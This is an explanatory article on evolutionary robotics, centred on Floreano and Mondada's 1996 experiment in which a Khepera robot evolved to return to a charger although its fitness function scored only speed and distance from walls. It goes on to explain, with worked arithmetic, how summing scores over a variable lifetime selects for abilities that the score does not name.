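# How selection for longer survival produces abilities that the fitness function does not specify

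## How robots are evolved and what a fitness function does

In evolutionary robotics, researchers breed a robot's control system instead of writing it. They start with a population of random controllers, test each one on a robot, score it, and make the next population from copies of the high scorers. The fitness function is the formula that turns a robot's behaviour into a score. It determines how many offspring each controller gets, and it is the main place where the researchers state what they want.

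Some evolved robots have acquired abilities that their fitness function does not specify. In a 1996 experiment, a small wheeled robot evolved to return to a battery charger shortly before its charge ran out, although its score depended only on its speed and its distance from the walls.

### Where the idea came from

Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace the idea of evolving robots to Alan Turing. In the 1950s Turing suggested that machines able to adapt and learn would be too difficult for a person to design, but that mutation and selective reproduction might produce them. In 1984 the neurophysiologist Valentino Braitenberg made the idea concrete with a thought experiment, which Floreano, Mondada and colleagues retell in *A.I. 101*. Simple wheeled robots drive around on a table, and some fall off. Whenever one falls,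 somebody picks another that is still on the table, without scoring the robots, and builds a copy of it, occasionally making a small mistake such as reversing an electrical connection. Most mistakes don't help, but one that happens to keep its robot on the table longer will appear in more and more of the copies.

Practical work began in the early 1990s, when some roboticists lost confidence in design by hand. Rodney Brooks and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had been building mobile robots in layers. They wired up one simple behaviour from sensors to motors, debugged it, and then added the next behaviour on top, with connections that could suppress the layers below. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), of the University of Sussex, expected hand design to become "prohibitively difficult" as robots grew more sophisticated. The designer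 has to foresee how the layers will affect one another, both inside the robot and through the world outside it, and the possible interactions multiply much faster than the layers do. Going from four layers to ten, for example, raises the number of pairs from six to forty-five. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands gave their proposed remedy the heading "Let's evolve robots instead". Floreano also credits them with naming the field.

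Harvey, Husbands and Cliff hoped to avoid having to work out each robot behaviour in advance. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (1992), they held that the experimenter need not assume anything about how a robot will achieve a behaviour, provided that the evaluation function includes the behaviour "directly or implicitly". This claim depends heavily on what counts as including a behaviour implicitly, which they did not specify.

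A group at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne had similar motives. According to Floreano and colleagues, its members thought that no designer could account for all the interactions between a robot and its surroundings, and they expected evolution to exploit those interactions and so find simpler circuits than engineers do. In the spring of 1994, the Lausanne and Sussex teams each reported robots that had evolved with little human intervention and could move by themselves in real environments. *Evolutionary Robotics* (Silva, Correia and Christensen, 2016) describes an earlier case on real hardware, a six-legged robot at the University of Southern California whose controllers evolved in 1992, but a human observer had to watch and score every trial.

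### One generation, step by step

These groups used a genetic algorithm, a search method that borrows copying, mutation and selection from biology. In the first Lausanne experiment, described in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent* (1994), Floreano and Mondada wanted a robot that would drive around a looped corridor without hitting the walls. Their robot, the Khepera, is a disc 55 millimetres across with two motor-driven wheels and eight infrared sensors that respond to nearby objects, six on one side and two on the other. A workstation a few rooms away, connected to the robot by a cable, ran the controllers and the genetic algorithm and supplied the power. *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (Floreano and Mondada, 1996) gives the numerical settings.

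Each controller is a small artificial neural network. A unit in the network multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, sums the results, adds its own threshold, and passes the total through an S-shaped function whose output lies between 0 and 1. In the corridor experiment, eight input units received the sensor readings and two output units controlled the wheels. An output of 0.5 kept a wheel still, 1 drove it at full speed in one direction, and 0 drove it at full speed in the other.

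Every robot had the same wiring, but the connection strengths and thresholds differed from robot to robot. These twenty numbers are the robot's genome. Two later accounts of the work describe genomes made of bits, while the 1996 paper describes floating-point numbers, but this difference doesn't affect the argument. The computer created the first generation of 80 genomes by drawing each number at random between −0.5 and +0.5.

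There was only one physical robot, so the computer tested the 80 controllers on it one at a time. It loaded a genome into the network and let the robot move for 80 actions of 330 milliseconds each, a life of about 26 seconds, recording a score at every action. Then it spun the wheels at random speeds for five seconds, so that the next controller would not start where the last one had stopped, and loaded the next genome. Eighty lives and the intervals between them take roughly 42 minutes, which is consistent with the approximately 40 minutes that Floreano and Mondada report for a generation.

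Once all 80 had a score, the computer made 80 new genomes in three operations.

1. **Selection.** It rescaled the scores and handed out offspring by a lottery in which a genome's chances were proportional to its score. A genome with twice the average score could expect two copies of itself in the next generation. A poor one could still get lucky.
2. **Crossover.** It paired the copies at random, and with a probability of 0.1 a pair exchanged everything after a randomly chosen point in the list.
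3. **Mutation.** Each number had a probability of 0.2 of changing by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction. With twenty numbers, an average offspring differed from its parent in four places.

The new population replaced the old one entirely and the cycle began again. The best robots were close to optimal by about the fiftieth generation.

These details vary between laboratories. The Sussex group, which worked in simulation, kept 60 genomes, let them change in length, and copied the best one unchanged into the next generation. It also assigned offspring by rank rather than raw score. Cliff and colleagues calculate that their first-ranked genome would contribute, on average, nearly eight times its even share, which they call abnormally strong selection by the usual standards.

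In the Lausanne experiment, the connection strengths stayed fixed throughout a robot's life, so no robot learned while it drove. The robot also never received its score, because its network had no input for it. The score affected only how many copies the robot's genome was likely to leave.

### Why the controllers are neural networks

Random changes are useful to evolution only if some of them are small improvements. If changing one number in a genome usually ruined the robot's behaviour, offspring would rarely behave like their successful parents, and selection could not accumulate improvements. Floreano and Mondada chose neural networks partly because a small change in the network usually makes a small change in what the robot does. They add that this holds "at least for feed-forward architectures", meaning networks in which signals travel only from sensors to motors.

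Many evolved controllers are instead recurrent networks, in which some units receive the network's own activity from a moment earlier along with the present sensor readings. The same reading can therefore lead to different actions, depending on what the robot has just been doing.

A reactive controller, by contrast, is one whose output depends only on its present readings. In the corridor experiment, Floreano and Mondada compared their evolved robot, whose two output units had recurrent connections, with a simple hand-designed controller of a type described by Braitenberg, which was symmetrical and had no feedback. When the hand-designed controller met an obstacle directly in front, its left and right sides gave the same signal, so it could not turn away and got stuck. The evolved robot never got stuck, but the circuit that made this possible was more complicated than hand-designed circuits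 for similar behaviour. Floreano and colleagues concede this, and evolution did not produce the simplicity they had hoped for here.

### What the score adds up

The fitness function in the corridor experiment awards points at every time step by the formula

Φ = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i).

V is the average speed at which the wheels turn, Δv is the difference between the two wheels' speeds, taking direction into account, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three run from 0 to 1. A robot that drives straight at full speed with a wall faintly in range, say i = 0.2, scores 0.8 for that step. One that spins on the spot at full speed scores 0, because its wheels turn in opposite directions and Δv is 1. Because of the square root, even a small speed difference lowers the score noticeably, and a Δv of only 0.04 cuts the middle factor to 0.8.

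All three quantities come from the robot's own wheels and sensors. Floreano and Mondada wanted this because a robot that can measure its performance without an outside observer could in principle keep evolving anywhere. The Sussex simulations instead scored a robot by its distance from the centre of an arena, which the simulator can compute but the robot has no sensor to measure.

Points from single steps do not decide anything by themselves. The computer adds them up over the robot's life and divides by a fixed number, so that

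F = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_L) / T,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the per-step scores, L is the robot's lifetime in steps, and T is the same for every robot. In the corridor every robot lived for exactly 80 actions. L and T were then equal, and fitness was simply the average score per step. An experimenter can also let the lifetime vary, for example by giving the robot a battery that runs down and ending the trial when it is empty, with T as an upper limit. Fitness then depends on two things, how well the robot does per step and how many steps it lives to take, because any step after its death adds nothing to the sum.

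Silva and colleagues describe the fitness score as sparse feedback, a single measure of overall performance. It does not show how much each action contributed to the total, and two robots that reach the same total in different ways are equally likely to produce offspring.

### Abilities outside the score

Even the corridor robots evolved traits that the formula does not specify. The Khepera is round and its wheels turn both ways, so driving in either direction scores the same. Yet all the best robots drove with the six-sensor side in front. Robots that went the other way had only two sensors to detect what was ahead, tended to get stuck in corners, and soon disappeared from the population. The best robots also settled on a moderate speed, although the formula gives higher scores for driving faster. Floreano and Mondada report about three quarters of the maximum speed, and Floreano and Keller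 about half. Floreano and Keller also report that when the experimenters raised the speed artificially, the robots collided often, because the sensors refreshed only about every 300 milliseconds and a fast robot detected walls too late.

In the Sussex simulations, Cliff and colleagues gave a simulated robot six touch sensors and two crude light detectors and placed it near the wall of a round arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. Each life lasted 100 steps, and the robot collected more points the nearer it was to the centre. Each controller had eight trials from different starting positions, and only the worst score counted. The score included no term for light or vision. Yet when the researchers analysed one of the best evolved networks, they found that it steered by its light detectors alone. The touch sensors had become unnecessary, and mutation had turned the unit that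 once served one of them into an extra stage of visual processing.

Typically, between three and five of every eight Sussex populations improved only moderately on the random controllers they had started from, so such results were common but far from certain. The researchers had also planned for vision, even though the fitness formula did not include it. They chose a task that a robot could hardly do by touch and put light detectors on its body.

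Floreano and Mondada also came to think that a carefully engineered fitness function defeats much of the purpose of evolving a robot. Writing one takes effort and trial and error even for a simple task, and the experimenter still chooses the resulting behaviour. If every wanted behaviour needs its own term in the formula, the experimenter has only moved the design work from the controller to the formula. The hope of the early 1990s therefore depended on short formulas that leave most of the behaviour to the surroundings (later called implicit fitness functions), and on selection to supply the rest.

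Only the fitness score affects which robots leave offspring, which raises the question of how selection can produce an ability that the score does not measure. The corridor and arena examples suggest that a trait left out of the formula can spread if it raises something the formula does measure. They do not show whether this extends to abilities with several parts, such as keeping track of a falling battery and finding the way to a charger in time. When such an ability does appear, the reason is also unclear. The task may have required it, the designer may have arranged for it without writing it into the formula, or one population may simply have happened upon it. On the last possibility, the review *Evolutionary robotics* states that a result obtained once proves only that the result is possible. In 1996, Floreano and Mondada proposed that more complex behaviour need not be specified in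 the fitness function, and that changing the robot's body and surroundings could be enough to produce it. To test this, they took the corridor robot, simplified its formula, and gave it a battery that could run out.

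## The robot that evolved to return to its charger

Floreano and Mondada treated the corridor experiment as a test of their method and a benchmark for the battery experiment. Its fitness formula, V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i), has one factor for speed, one for driving straight and one for avoiding walls. In *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics*, Floreano explains that all three were needed. Without the speed factor, a robot could get the maximum score by standing still far from a wall, and without the straightness factor, it could do so by spinning on the spot. Without the wall factor, evolution would produce robots that drove straight ahead at full speed until they hit something.

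In *Evolution of neural control structures*, Mondada and Floreano describe adding the straightness factor after preliminary runs in which they scored the robots by V(1 − i) alone. They had chosen that formula because it seemed the best measure of the behaviour they wanted. The robots evolved to drive in circles slightly smaller than the widest open space in the maze, which kept their wheels turning fast and the walls at a distance. The researchers wanted robots that travelled, so they added a penalty for turning and tried several versions before settling on the square root. For the experiment with the battery, they went back to V(1 − i).

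With the full formula, the best robots of the first generations moved straight ahead at only about 2 millimetres per second, while most of the others turned on the spot. By about the fiftieth generation, the best robots had reached a stable balance between the three factors, and after that only their speed increased.

The corridor robots developed a preferred front in all three runs, each of which started with different random connection strengths. Published figures for their moderate cruising speed range from about half to about three quarters of the maximum, and Mondada and Floreano give about 70 per cent. The original 1994 report by Floreano and Mondada is the most useful because it gives the speed itself. The best robots peaked at 48 millimetres per second in the clear parts of the corridor, which was 60 per cent of their maximum of 80. The disagreement matters little here because every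 figure is well below the maximum, and the speed remained well below it when the researchers continued evolution to generation 200.

A faster robot had little margin for error in the corridor. At 80 millimetres per second, it would travel 24 millimetres between sensor readings. The corridor was only 8 centimetres wide in places and the robot was 5.5 centimetres across, which left little more than a centimetre on either side.

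Both traits were fairly simple, a choice of direction and a choice of speed. Returning to a charger is harder because the robot has to leave it, keep some track of its remaining energy, and get back before the energy runs out.

### An arena with a charger

For the second experiment, Floreano and Mondada built a plain rectangular arena, 40 by 45 centimetres, with the same polystyrene walls and grey paper floor as the corridor. In one corner they put a tower 25 centimetres high with 15 small lamps pointing into the arena. The room had no other light. They painted the corner of the floor under the tower black, out to a radius of about 8 centimetres. This patch was the charging area and covered roughly 3 per cent of the floor.

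The researchers simulated both the battery and the charger. The Khepera's own battery lasts about 40 minutes and takes another 30 to recharge, and they estimated that an evolutionary run with it would take about six years. The simulated battery lost a fixed amount of charge at every time step and became full again the instant the robot passed over the black patch. Each robot started with a full battery, which lasted 50 steps of 380 milliseconds, or about 20 seconds, and its life ended if the battery ran out. The researchers limited each life to 150 steps, a little under a minute, because a robot that stayed on the charging area or crossed it regularly could otherwise have lived indefinitely.

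The robot also had more sensors than in the corridor. Besides the eight proximity readings, its network received the following inputs:

- two readings of ambient light, from sensors on opposite sides of the body
- a signal from a sensor under the robot, which was on everywhere except over the black patch
- the charge remaining in the battery.

According to Floreano and Keller, the two light sensors allowed the robot to locate the tower but not to tell precisely how far away it was.

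These twelve inputs fed five hidden units, which had recurrent connections among themselves and drove the two motor units. The genome grew from 20 numbers to 102, one for each connection and threshold, and the experimenters again started all of them at small random values. Floreano and Mondada did not try to find the best number of hidden units or the best wiring. Floreano stresses in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* that neither the network nor the fitness function contained explicit information about the charger's existence or location.

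The population had 100 genomes instead of 80. The probabilities of crossover and mutation were unchanged, but the genome was longer, so an average offspring now differed from its parent in about twenty places.

### What earned points

The per-step score was

Φ = V (1 − i),

with V and i measured as in the corridor. Suppose that a robot's wheels turn at 0.9 of full speed and its strongest proximity reading is 0.1. It scores 0.81 for that step. The score is the same whether the robot is heading for the charger, driving away from it or circling, and whether its battery is full or nearly empty.

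The computer added up these scores over the robot's life and divided the total by 150, however long the robot had lived. Steps on the black patch scored zero. This rule made little difference, because the researchers later found that the formula gave values very close to zero there anyway. The patch was small and lay between two walls, so a robot on it could not move fast or get away from the walls.

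The experiment rewarded robots for moving their wheels fast while away from walls, with the reward summed over a life whose length could vary. Robots earned no points for recharging, approaching the light or arriving on time. Recharging could help a robot only by giving it more steps in which to collect points.

Floreano and Mondada pointed out that a robot might do reasonably well without ever recharging, by moving in circles at full speed in the middle of the arena. They had good reason to expect this because their preliminary maze robots had done much the same under the same formula. They regarded using the charger as one strategy that might appear and wanted to see whether it would.

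### Ten days in a dark room

The researchers left the robot in the dark room with the lamp tower and followed its progress from their workstation. They occasionally replaced a blown bulb but never stopped the run, which lasted ten days and 240 generations. A generation took about 45 minutes at first and longer later, because robots that found the charging area lived longer and took more time to test. Floreano gives the total as approximately 250 hours, an average of just over an hour per generation.

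The population's average fitness and the fitness of its best member rose steadily and were still rising when the run ended. The arena was too small for any robot to reach the theoretical maximum of 1. Floreano and Mondada calculated from the robot's top speed and surroundings that the highest achievable fitness was about 0.7.

Mondada and Floreano report that lifetimes also grew, reaching the limit of 150 steps after 150 generations. Over the remaining 90 generations, fitness kept improving and the best robots spent less time on the black charging area. A robot that already lived for the full 150 steps could raise its fitness only by scoring more per step. Since steps on the charging area earned nothing, leaving it quickly was one of the few improvements still available.

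These curves cannot show whether the robots timed their returns to the charger to their battery level, or even whether they steered towards it. A full charge was enough for about a metre and a half of driving at top speed, two and a half times the arena's diagonal, so a robot that drove around a lot might cross the black patch by luck. To find out what the robots were doing, the researchers took the best individual of the last generation, fitted the robot with a small laser receiver that tracked its position, and studied its behaviour in detail.

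### How the best robot behaved

In the first test, they put this robot on the charging area, facing the light. It drove out at once and moved around the arena. It came back when its battery had fallen to about a tenth of full charge, enough for about five more steps, or less than two seconds. Then it turned round and left again. It repeated this cycle very regularly throughout the test, staying on the black patch only long enough to turn and leave. Mondada and Floreano estimate that it spent about 90 per cent of its time elsewhere.

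In later accounts, the robot returned with even less energy left. Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, say that the best robots always arrived with two or three steps of energy left. Floreano gives about 2 per cent, which would be a single step. The figure of 10 per cent, which Floreano and Keller repeat, may refer to a slightly earlier moment in the return or to a different test, but the publications do not explain the difference. They agree that the robot reliably returned with little energy left. If it had been crossing the patch by luck, it would often have come back with a half-full battery. A further comparison showed that it steered around the charging area when its battery was full and went straight there when the battery was almost empty.

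Returning late made sense under this formula because the robot earned no points for a few steps on every visit. If it had gone back with plenty of energy left, it would have needed more visits and spent more of its life earning no points.

Away from the charger, the robot drove in nearly straight lines until it was very close to a wall. It then turned sharply, always to the right, by running one wheel forwards and the other backwards at full power. It usually made three or four such turns before heading for the charger. When it set off for the charger varied with its position in the arena. Its route varied even from the same starting point, because of sensor noise, friction, and activity left over in its recurrent connections, so it was not repeating one fixed path to the charger's corner.

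The robot drove in straight paths even though the researchers had removed the straightness factor from the fitness function. Floreano and Mondada list straight driving, along with finding the charger and returning in time, among the abilities that the robot developed because they indirectly raised its score. This is plausible, since a robot that spins in the middle of the arena never reaches the charger, but they did not separately test what made the paths straight.

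Two differences from the corridor robots suggest that such traits depend closely on the surroundings. The homing robot drove at nearly full speed even though its sensors refreshed slightly less often, presumably because it had more room to notice a wall. It also seems to have preferred the opposite direction. The plot of its motors shows it moving "backward" most of the time, and in another experiment with the same robot, Mondada and Floreano use that word for the side with only two proximity sensors. If the word means the same here, the front that emerged in the corridor evolved in response to sharp corners and narrow passages, and a robot in an open arena needed it less.

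When Floreano and Mondada started the robot from many positions and headings around the arena, it missed the charging area from a few of them, usually by no more than a few millimetres and at worst by 3 centimetres. It could reach the charger from the same places if it was already moving when it passed through them, because its recurrent connections then carried some information about what it had just been doing. Once it had found the charger, it always returned many times. The researchers suspected that the robot missed because its evolution was incomplete, which fits with fitness still rising when they stopped.

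### Moving the light

Two later tests showed how the robot identified the charging area. In one, the researchers left the battery uncharged when the robot arrived, and the robot kept moving about on the black patch until its energy ran out. In the other, they moved the lamp tower to a different corner but left the black patch where it was. The robot drove to the light and searched the area around it, in wider paths than before, until the battery ran out. Floreano concludes that the robot had learned to associate the light with the charger, since the light's position was the only landmark it could use to locate the charging area.

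The robot could return to a lit corner when its battery was low, which is a narrower ability than finding a charger. The charger had been in the lit corner throughout the robot's evolution. The corridor robots had been more adaptable. Floreano and Mondada had tested some of them among unfamiliar objects, in sunlight, under other lamps, and with their controllers moved to other Khepera robots. They still drove without touching anything.

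The population adapted to a changed arena much better than the individual robot did. Floreano continued evolving the whole population of generation 240 with the light in each of the other three corners in turn, keeping the charger's position and the fitness formula the same. The initial drop in performance was not drastic, probably because some robots that had been mediocre in the old arrangement did better in the new one. In two of the new arrangements, evolution took about 20 generations to produce a robot as good as the best one in the original arena, less than a tenth of the original time. Recovery was faster still when the light stood in the corner diagonally opposite the charger.

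Homing therefore reappeared in three new arrangements without any new term in the formula. Every run began with robots that could already drive, avoid walls and respond to a falling battery, so the three successes were not independent, and the robots had only to change how they used the light. Floreano then took the population from one of the slower cases and put the light back in its original corner. The best robots lost very little, but the population's average did not improve over 30 further generations. He suggests that the population had by then lost much of its genetic variety, and doubts that an ordinary genetic algorithm could keep readapting indefinitely.

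### The second run and the failure with obstacles

Floreano and Mondada repeated the original experiment from different random connection strengths and obtained comparable performance in 150 generations instead of 240. They mention this in a single sentence, without curves or a detailed analysis of the new robots. The repeat makes it unlikely that homing was an accident of one starting population. We can't tell how often evolution would succeed, though, because the paper does not report how many runs they attempted. Each run took ten days of robot time, so a long series was hardly practical.

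The researchers had much less success when they added small round obstacles, made of the same material as the walls, to the arena. When the obstacles were present from the first generation, the robots never learned to reach the charging area regularly.

Next, the researchers let the robots evolve in the empty arena until they could locate the charger, and only then added the obstacles. They hoped that this would again let a small change in a genome bring a small gain in fitness. The experiment took almost 1,000 hours, about four times as long as the original run. The robots adapted to some degree, but even the best ones could reach the charging area from only a very few starting positions.

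This failure limits what we can conclude from the main result. Recharging was as valuable among the obstacles as in the empty arena, since a robot that reached the charger still got more time to score, but evolution could not produce a robot that exploited this advantage well. An indirect reward for an ability is therefore not enough for it to evolve. Some robots must already have part of the ability, and mutations must be able to improve it a little at a time.

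Floreano and Mondada acknowledged that the result raised "a serious question" about harsher environments. They proposed two remedies but tested neither in this experiment. Robots might adjust their networks during their lives, so that less of the behaviour would have to evolve in advance. Or the genome might describe the network more compactly, instead of listing every connection separately.

### Was it the surroundings?

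The two experiments used almost the same formula but produced very different robots. In their later review, Floreano and Mondada attribute the difference mainly to the environment, rather than to the formula or the design of the network. They count the robot's own body and sensors as part of the environment.

Their evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. Between the corridor and the arena they changed the shape of the space, added a light and a charger, gave the robot a battery and four more inputs, added hidden units to its network, and removed a factor from the fitness formula. Any of these changes may have mattered. The closest thing to a control is the preliminary maze runs, which used the same formula as the arena, V(1 − i), but robots without a battery. Those robots evolved to drive in circles, which strongly suggests that the formula alone does not lead to homing. A more direct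 test would have been to evolve robots in the same arena with a battery that never ran down, but the 1996 paper does not report such a test.

An earlier simulation by Floreano gives some independent support. Its agents found food outside their nest but could eat it only inside, and their fitness was the number of food items they ate. They evolved to visit the nest periodically, although nest visits did not themselves count toward the score. Floreano and Mondada compare this to battery recharging. But nest visits were tied more directly to fitness than recharging was, because an agent that never went to the nest could not score, while a robot in the arena could collect points for 50 steps without going near the charger.

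The 1996 paper also describes fitness as "a general survival criterion", but this matches the formula only loosely. A robot that parked on the charging area for all 150 steps would have survived as long as the rules allowed and scored zero, whereas one that drove well for 50 steps and then ran out of energy would have scored more and left more offspring. The later review describes the criterion more accurately as keeping "the wheels moving and the sensor activations low". Selection favoured long life only in robots that used the extra time to drive. Floreano and Mondada suggested that it would be interesting to repeat the experiment with no fitness function and simply reproduce the individuals that lived longest, but they left this for the future.

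## Why a longer life selects for abilities nobody scored

Suppose that a robot in the arena scores about the same amount, s, at every step. If it lives for L steps, its points add up to s times L, and its fitness is

F = sL / T,

where T is the fixed divisor, 150 in the arena. Lifetime multiplies the score, so living 10 per cent longer raises fitness exactly as much as scoring 10 per cent more at every step. A robot that recharges leaves more offspring for that reason alone, provided that recharging doesn't cost it too many points.

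Robots also had more room to improve their lifetime than their driving. A robot that scores 0.6 per step can raise that score by at most two thirds, because the per-step score can't exceed 1. But a robot that lives for only one battery charge, or 50 steps, can triple its life by recharging until it reaches the 150-step limit.

### How much a recharge was worth

The figures below are rough, illustrative estimates based on the limits of the 1996 experiment, not measurements. They assume that every robot scores 0.6 per step away from the charger and zero while on it.

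- A robot that spins in the open until its battery dies lives for 50 steps and collects 30 points. Its fitness is 30/150, or 0.20.
- A robot that crosses the charger by chance at step 30, and never again, gets a full battery at that moment and lives for 80 steps. Its fitness is about 0.32.
- A robot that returns regularly lives for all 150 steps. If it spends 10 of them on the charger, it collects points on the other 140, and its fitness is 0.56.

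The regular homer has so much more time that it could drive badly enough to cut its score per step from 0.6 to 0.22 and still narrowly beat the spinning robot.

If 5 per cent of the robots are wanderers, which inherit a way of driving that takes them across the charger once, and the other 95 per cent spin, the average fitness is 0.05 × 0.32 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.206. The wanderers contribute 0.016 of that, so in the offspring lottery they can expect 0.016/0.206, or about 7.8 per cent, of the next generation. If all their offspring inherited the habit, the ratio of wanderers to spinners would grow by a factor of 1.6 every generation, and wanderers would be in the majority after seven generations.

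The real population changed much more slowly, and its fitness was still rising after 240 generations. Mutation often damages a useful habit, and the better habits had to arise before selection could spread them. Floreano and Mondada also rescaled the fitness values linearly before the lottery, which keeps the robots in the same order but can widen or narrow the gaps between them. If the rescaling had given the wanderers twice the average number of offspring, their share would have risen to 10 per cent instead of 7.8.

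### When the argument works

The argument depends on each step of life adding points. Suppose the researchers had subtracted 1 from every per-step score. In the corridor, where every robot lived for 80 steps, this would have lowered every robot's fitness by the same amount and left their order unchanged. In the arena, it would have reversed the order, putting the robot that died first ahead. The spinning robot would have lost 0.4 points on each of 50 steps, for a fitness of −0.13. The homer would have lost 0.4 points on each of 140 steps and a full point on each of the 10 it spent on the charger, for a fitness of −0.44.

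The same thing happens in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts an agent's behaviour to collect more reward, usually without breeding a population. The agent's total is again a sum over steps, and it stops changing when the trial, or episode, ends. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes an environment with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out or move to the third, which ends the episode. It does best to keep alternating if every step adds a point, and to end the episode at once if every step subtracts a point.

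*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) studied agents that learn to copy an expert. A second network scores how much each action resembles the expert's, and the agent's reward depends on that score. When the rewards were always positive, agents tended to move in loops instead of finishing the task, because finishing would have stopped the rewards.

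Jena and colleagues also worked out an idealised case in which an agent follows the expert until one step before the goal, then alternates between wrong and right actions forever. A reward's value is multiplied by a discount factor for each step of delay. Once this factor reaches about 0.62, looping yields at least as much total reward as finishing. In practice, the factor is close to 1.

When the rewards were always negative, the agents tried to end the episode quickly. In the simpler tasks, only reaching the goal could end it, so they learned to reach the goal even when the reward was the same negative number at every step and carried no information about the expert. This ability, too, was unscored. In tasks that could also end in failure, for instance by touching lava, negative rewards led to poor behaviour.

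Positive points favour longer survival only if a robot's behaviour can change how long it lives. Floreano and Mondada attribute the advantage of using the charger to summing fitness over a life of variable length. The corridor experiment also summed fitness, but over a life of fixed length. If the researchers had stopped every arena trial after 50 steps, a robot would have gained nothing by recharging and would have lost points with each step on the black patch.

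Offspring must also inherit whatever lengthened their parent's life. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, distinguish selection, which takes place within a generation and needs no genetic differences, from the evolutionary response to it, which does need them. For a single trait, biologists often calculate the response with the breeder's equation, which Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, gives as

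R = h²S.

S is the change selection makes in the trait's average within a generation, and R is the change that appears in the next generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from the kind of genetic difference parents pass on.

Suppose the five wanderers in every hundred crossed the charger only because the random spin between trials had left them pointing at it. They would still produce about 7.8 per cent of the offspring, but those offspring would be no more likely to cross it than any others. Heritability would be zero, so selection would not make crossing more common.

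Robots can, however, inherit a tendency to cross. With the same assumed scores, a controller with a 40 per cent chance of crossing the charger once in its life has an expected fitness of about 0.25, compared with 0.21 for one with a 10 per cent chance. Selection can favour the first, although each controller had only one life per generation and luck often hid the difference.

An incomplete ability must already bring some benefit. In the example, one chance crossing raises fitness from 0.20 to 0.32, and a second crossing 30 steps later would raise it to about 0.44. A slightly better ability to find the charger therefore raises fitness at every stage, at least in an empty arena. The obstacles in the later experiment probably removed many of these small gains, since a robot that headed for the charger only slightly better might still hit one on the way.

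Even in the empty arena, the early gains depended on how well competing robots scored. A spinning robot far from the walls might have scored close to 1 per step instead of 0.6. Its fitness would then be about 0.33, slightly more than a wanderer's 0.32, and selection would not favour a single lucky crossing. But a robot that never recharged had only 50 steps in which to score, so its fitness could not exceed one third. A regular homer with 140 scoring steps would beat it by averaging 0.36 per step. Whether evolution can get from spinning to homing therefore depends on the intermediate robots' scores as well as the final reward.

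The cost of the ability also has to stay below its benefit. If a robot spends c steps on the charger, and recharging changes its score per step from s to s′ and its lifetime from L to L′, then recharging pays when

s′(L′ − c) > sL.

The benefit was large in the arena, so this condition was easy to meet. If the battery had lasted 140 steps, a homing robot that spent 10 steps on the charger would have gained nothing over one that never recharged.

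### What survival alone would select

Floreano and Mondada proposed dropping the fitness function and reproducing the robots that live longest. In this arithmetic, that means giving a robot one point for every step it stays alive, whatever it does, so its fitness is L/T. The table compares this rule with the 1996 score, again assuming 0.6 per step away from the charger.

| Behaviour | Steps lived | Fitness with the 1996 score | Fitness with one point per step |
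|---|---|---|---|
| Spins until the battery is empty | 50 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Crosses the charger once, at step 30 | 80 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Drives onto the charger at step 30 and stays | 150 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Leaves the charger and returns regularly | 150 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

With one point per step survived, robots that reach the charger still outscore those that don't. But a robot parked on the charger scores the same as one that roams and returns. If roaming robots sometimes failed to get back, the parked robot would score higher on average. Selection for survival alone can explain why a robot reaches the charger, but not why it leaves or why it waits until its battery is low to return.

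With the 1996 score, parking at step 30 gives a fitness of only 0.12, less than never recharging at all.

Returning late brought a smaller advantage. A robot that comes back with a tenth of its charge left needs three visits in 150 steps. If the homer's 10 steps on the charger are split evenly among three visits, each visit takes a little over 3 steps. At that rate, a robot that came back with half its charge left would make five visits, spend about 17 steps on the charger and have a fitness of 0.53 instead of 0.56.

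By this estimate, returning late gave a robot about 5 per cent more offspring than returning at half charge, whereas recharging regularly gave it nearly three times as many as never recharging. This fits the experiment, in which the best robots cut their time on the charger mainly in the last 90 generations. Returning late was also risky, because a robot that missed the charger on its first return would have had a fitness of about 0.20. It therefore helped only robots that rarely missed.

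Reinforcement-learning researchers often reward survival deliberately, by adding a constant to the score for every step before the episode ends. *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on learning locomotion from human motion, includes such a term to discourage episodes from ending early. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), researchers trained a simulated walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested it without the bonus. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 did best. With no bonus, a basic walking gait was too hard for the algorithm to discover. With a bonus of 5, the algorithm exploited the bonus and neglected the other parts of the reward.

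The lifetime formula gives a likely reason. With a survival bonus b, the total becomes (s + b)L, so a larger bonus makes what the agent does with its time matter less. If b is 0, raising s from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the total by a third. If b is 5, the same improvement adds less than 4 per cent. Living 10 per cent longer raises the total by 10 per cent in both cases.

Survival alone can require some ability if the environment is hard enough. In *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016), a simulated agent moves around a grid containing food and poison. Its battery falls by 1 per cent at every step, and it never gets a positive reward for eating. An agent that acted at random could not stay alive for more than 25 steps. Survival was easier in the 1996 arena, where a robot that had found the charger could have survived by staying there.

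### Measuring selection on a trait

The score can favour homing without mentioning it because homing makes robots live longer. Other traits may spread because successful robots happen to have them. Biologists can describe both cases with an equation that George Price derived for the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. In slightly simplified notation, Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it as

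Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here z is a parent's value for the trait, and z̄ is the average over all parents. The parent's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the average number. Δz is the difference between the offspring's value and the parent's. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection and is positive when fitter parents tend to have higher values of the trait. The last term is the average of Δz weighted by fitness, and it includes changes caused by mutation.

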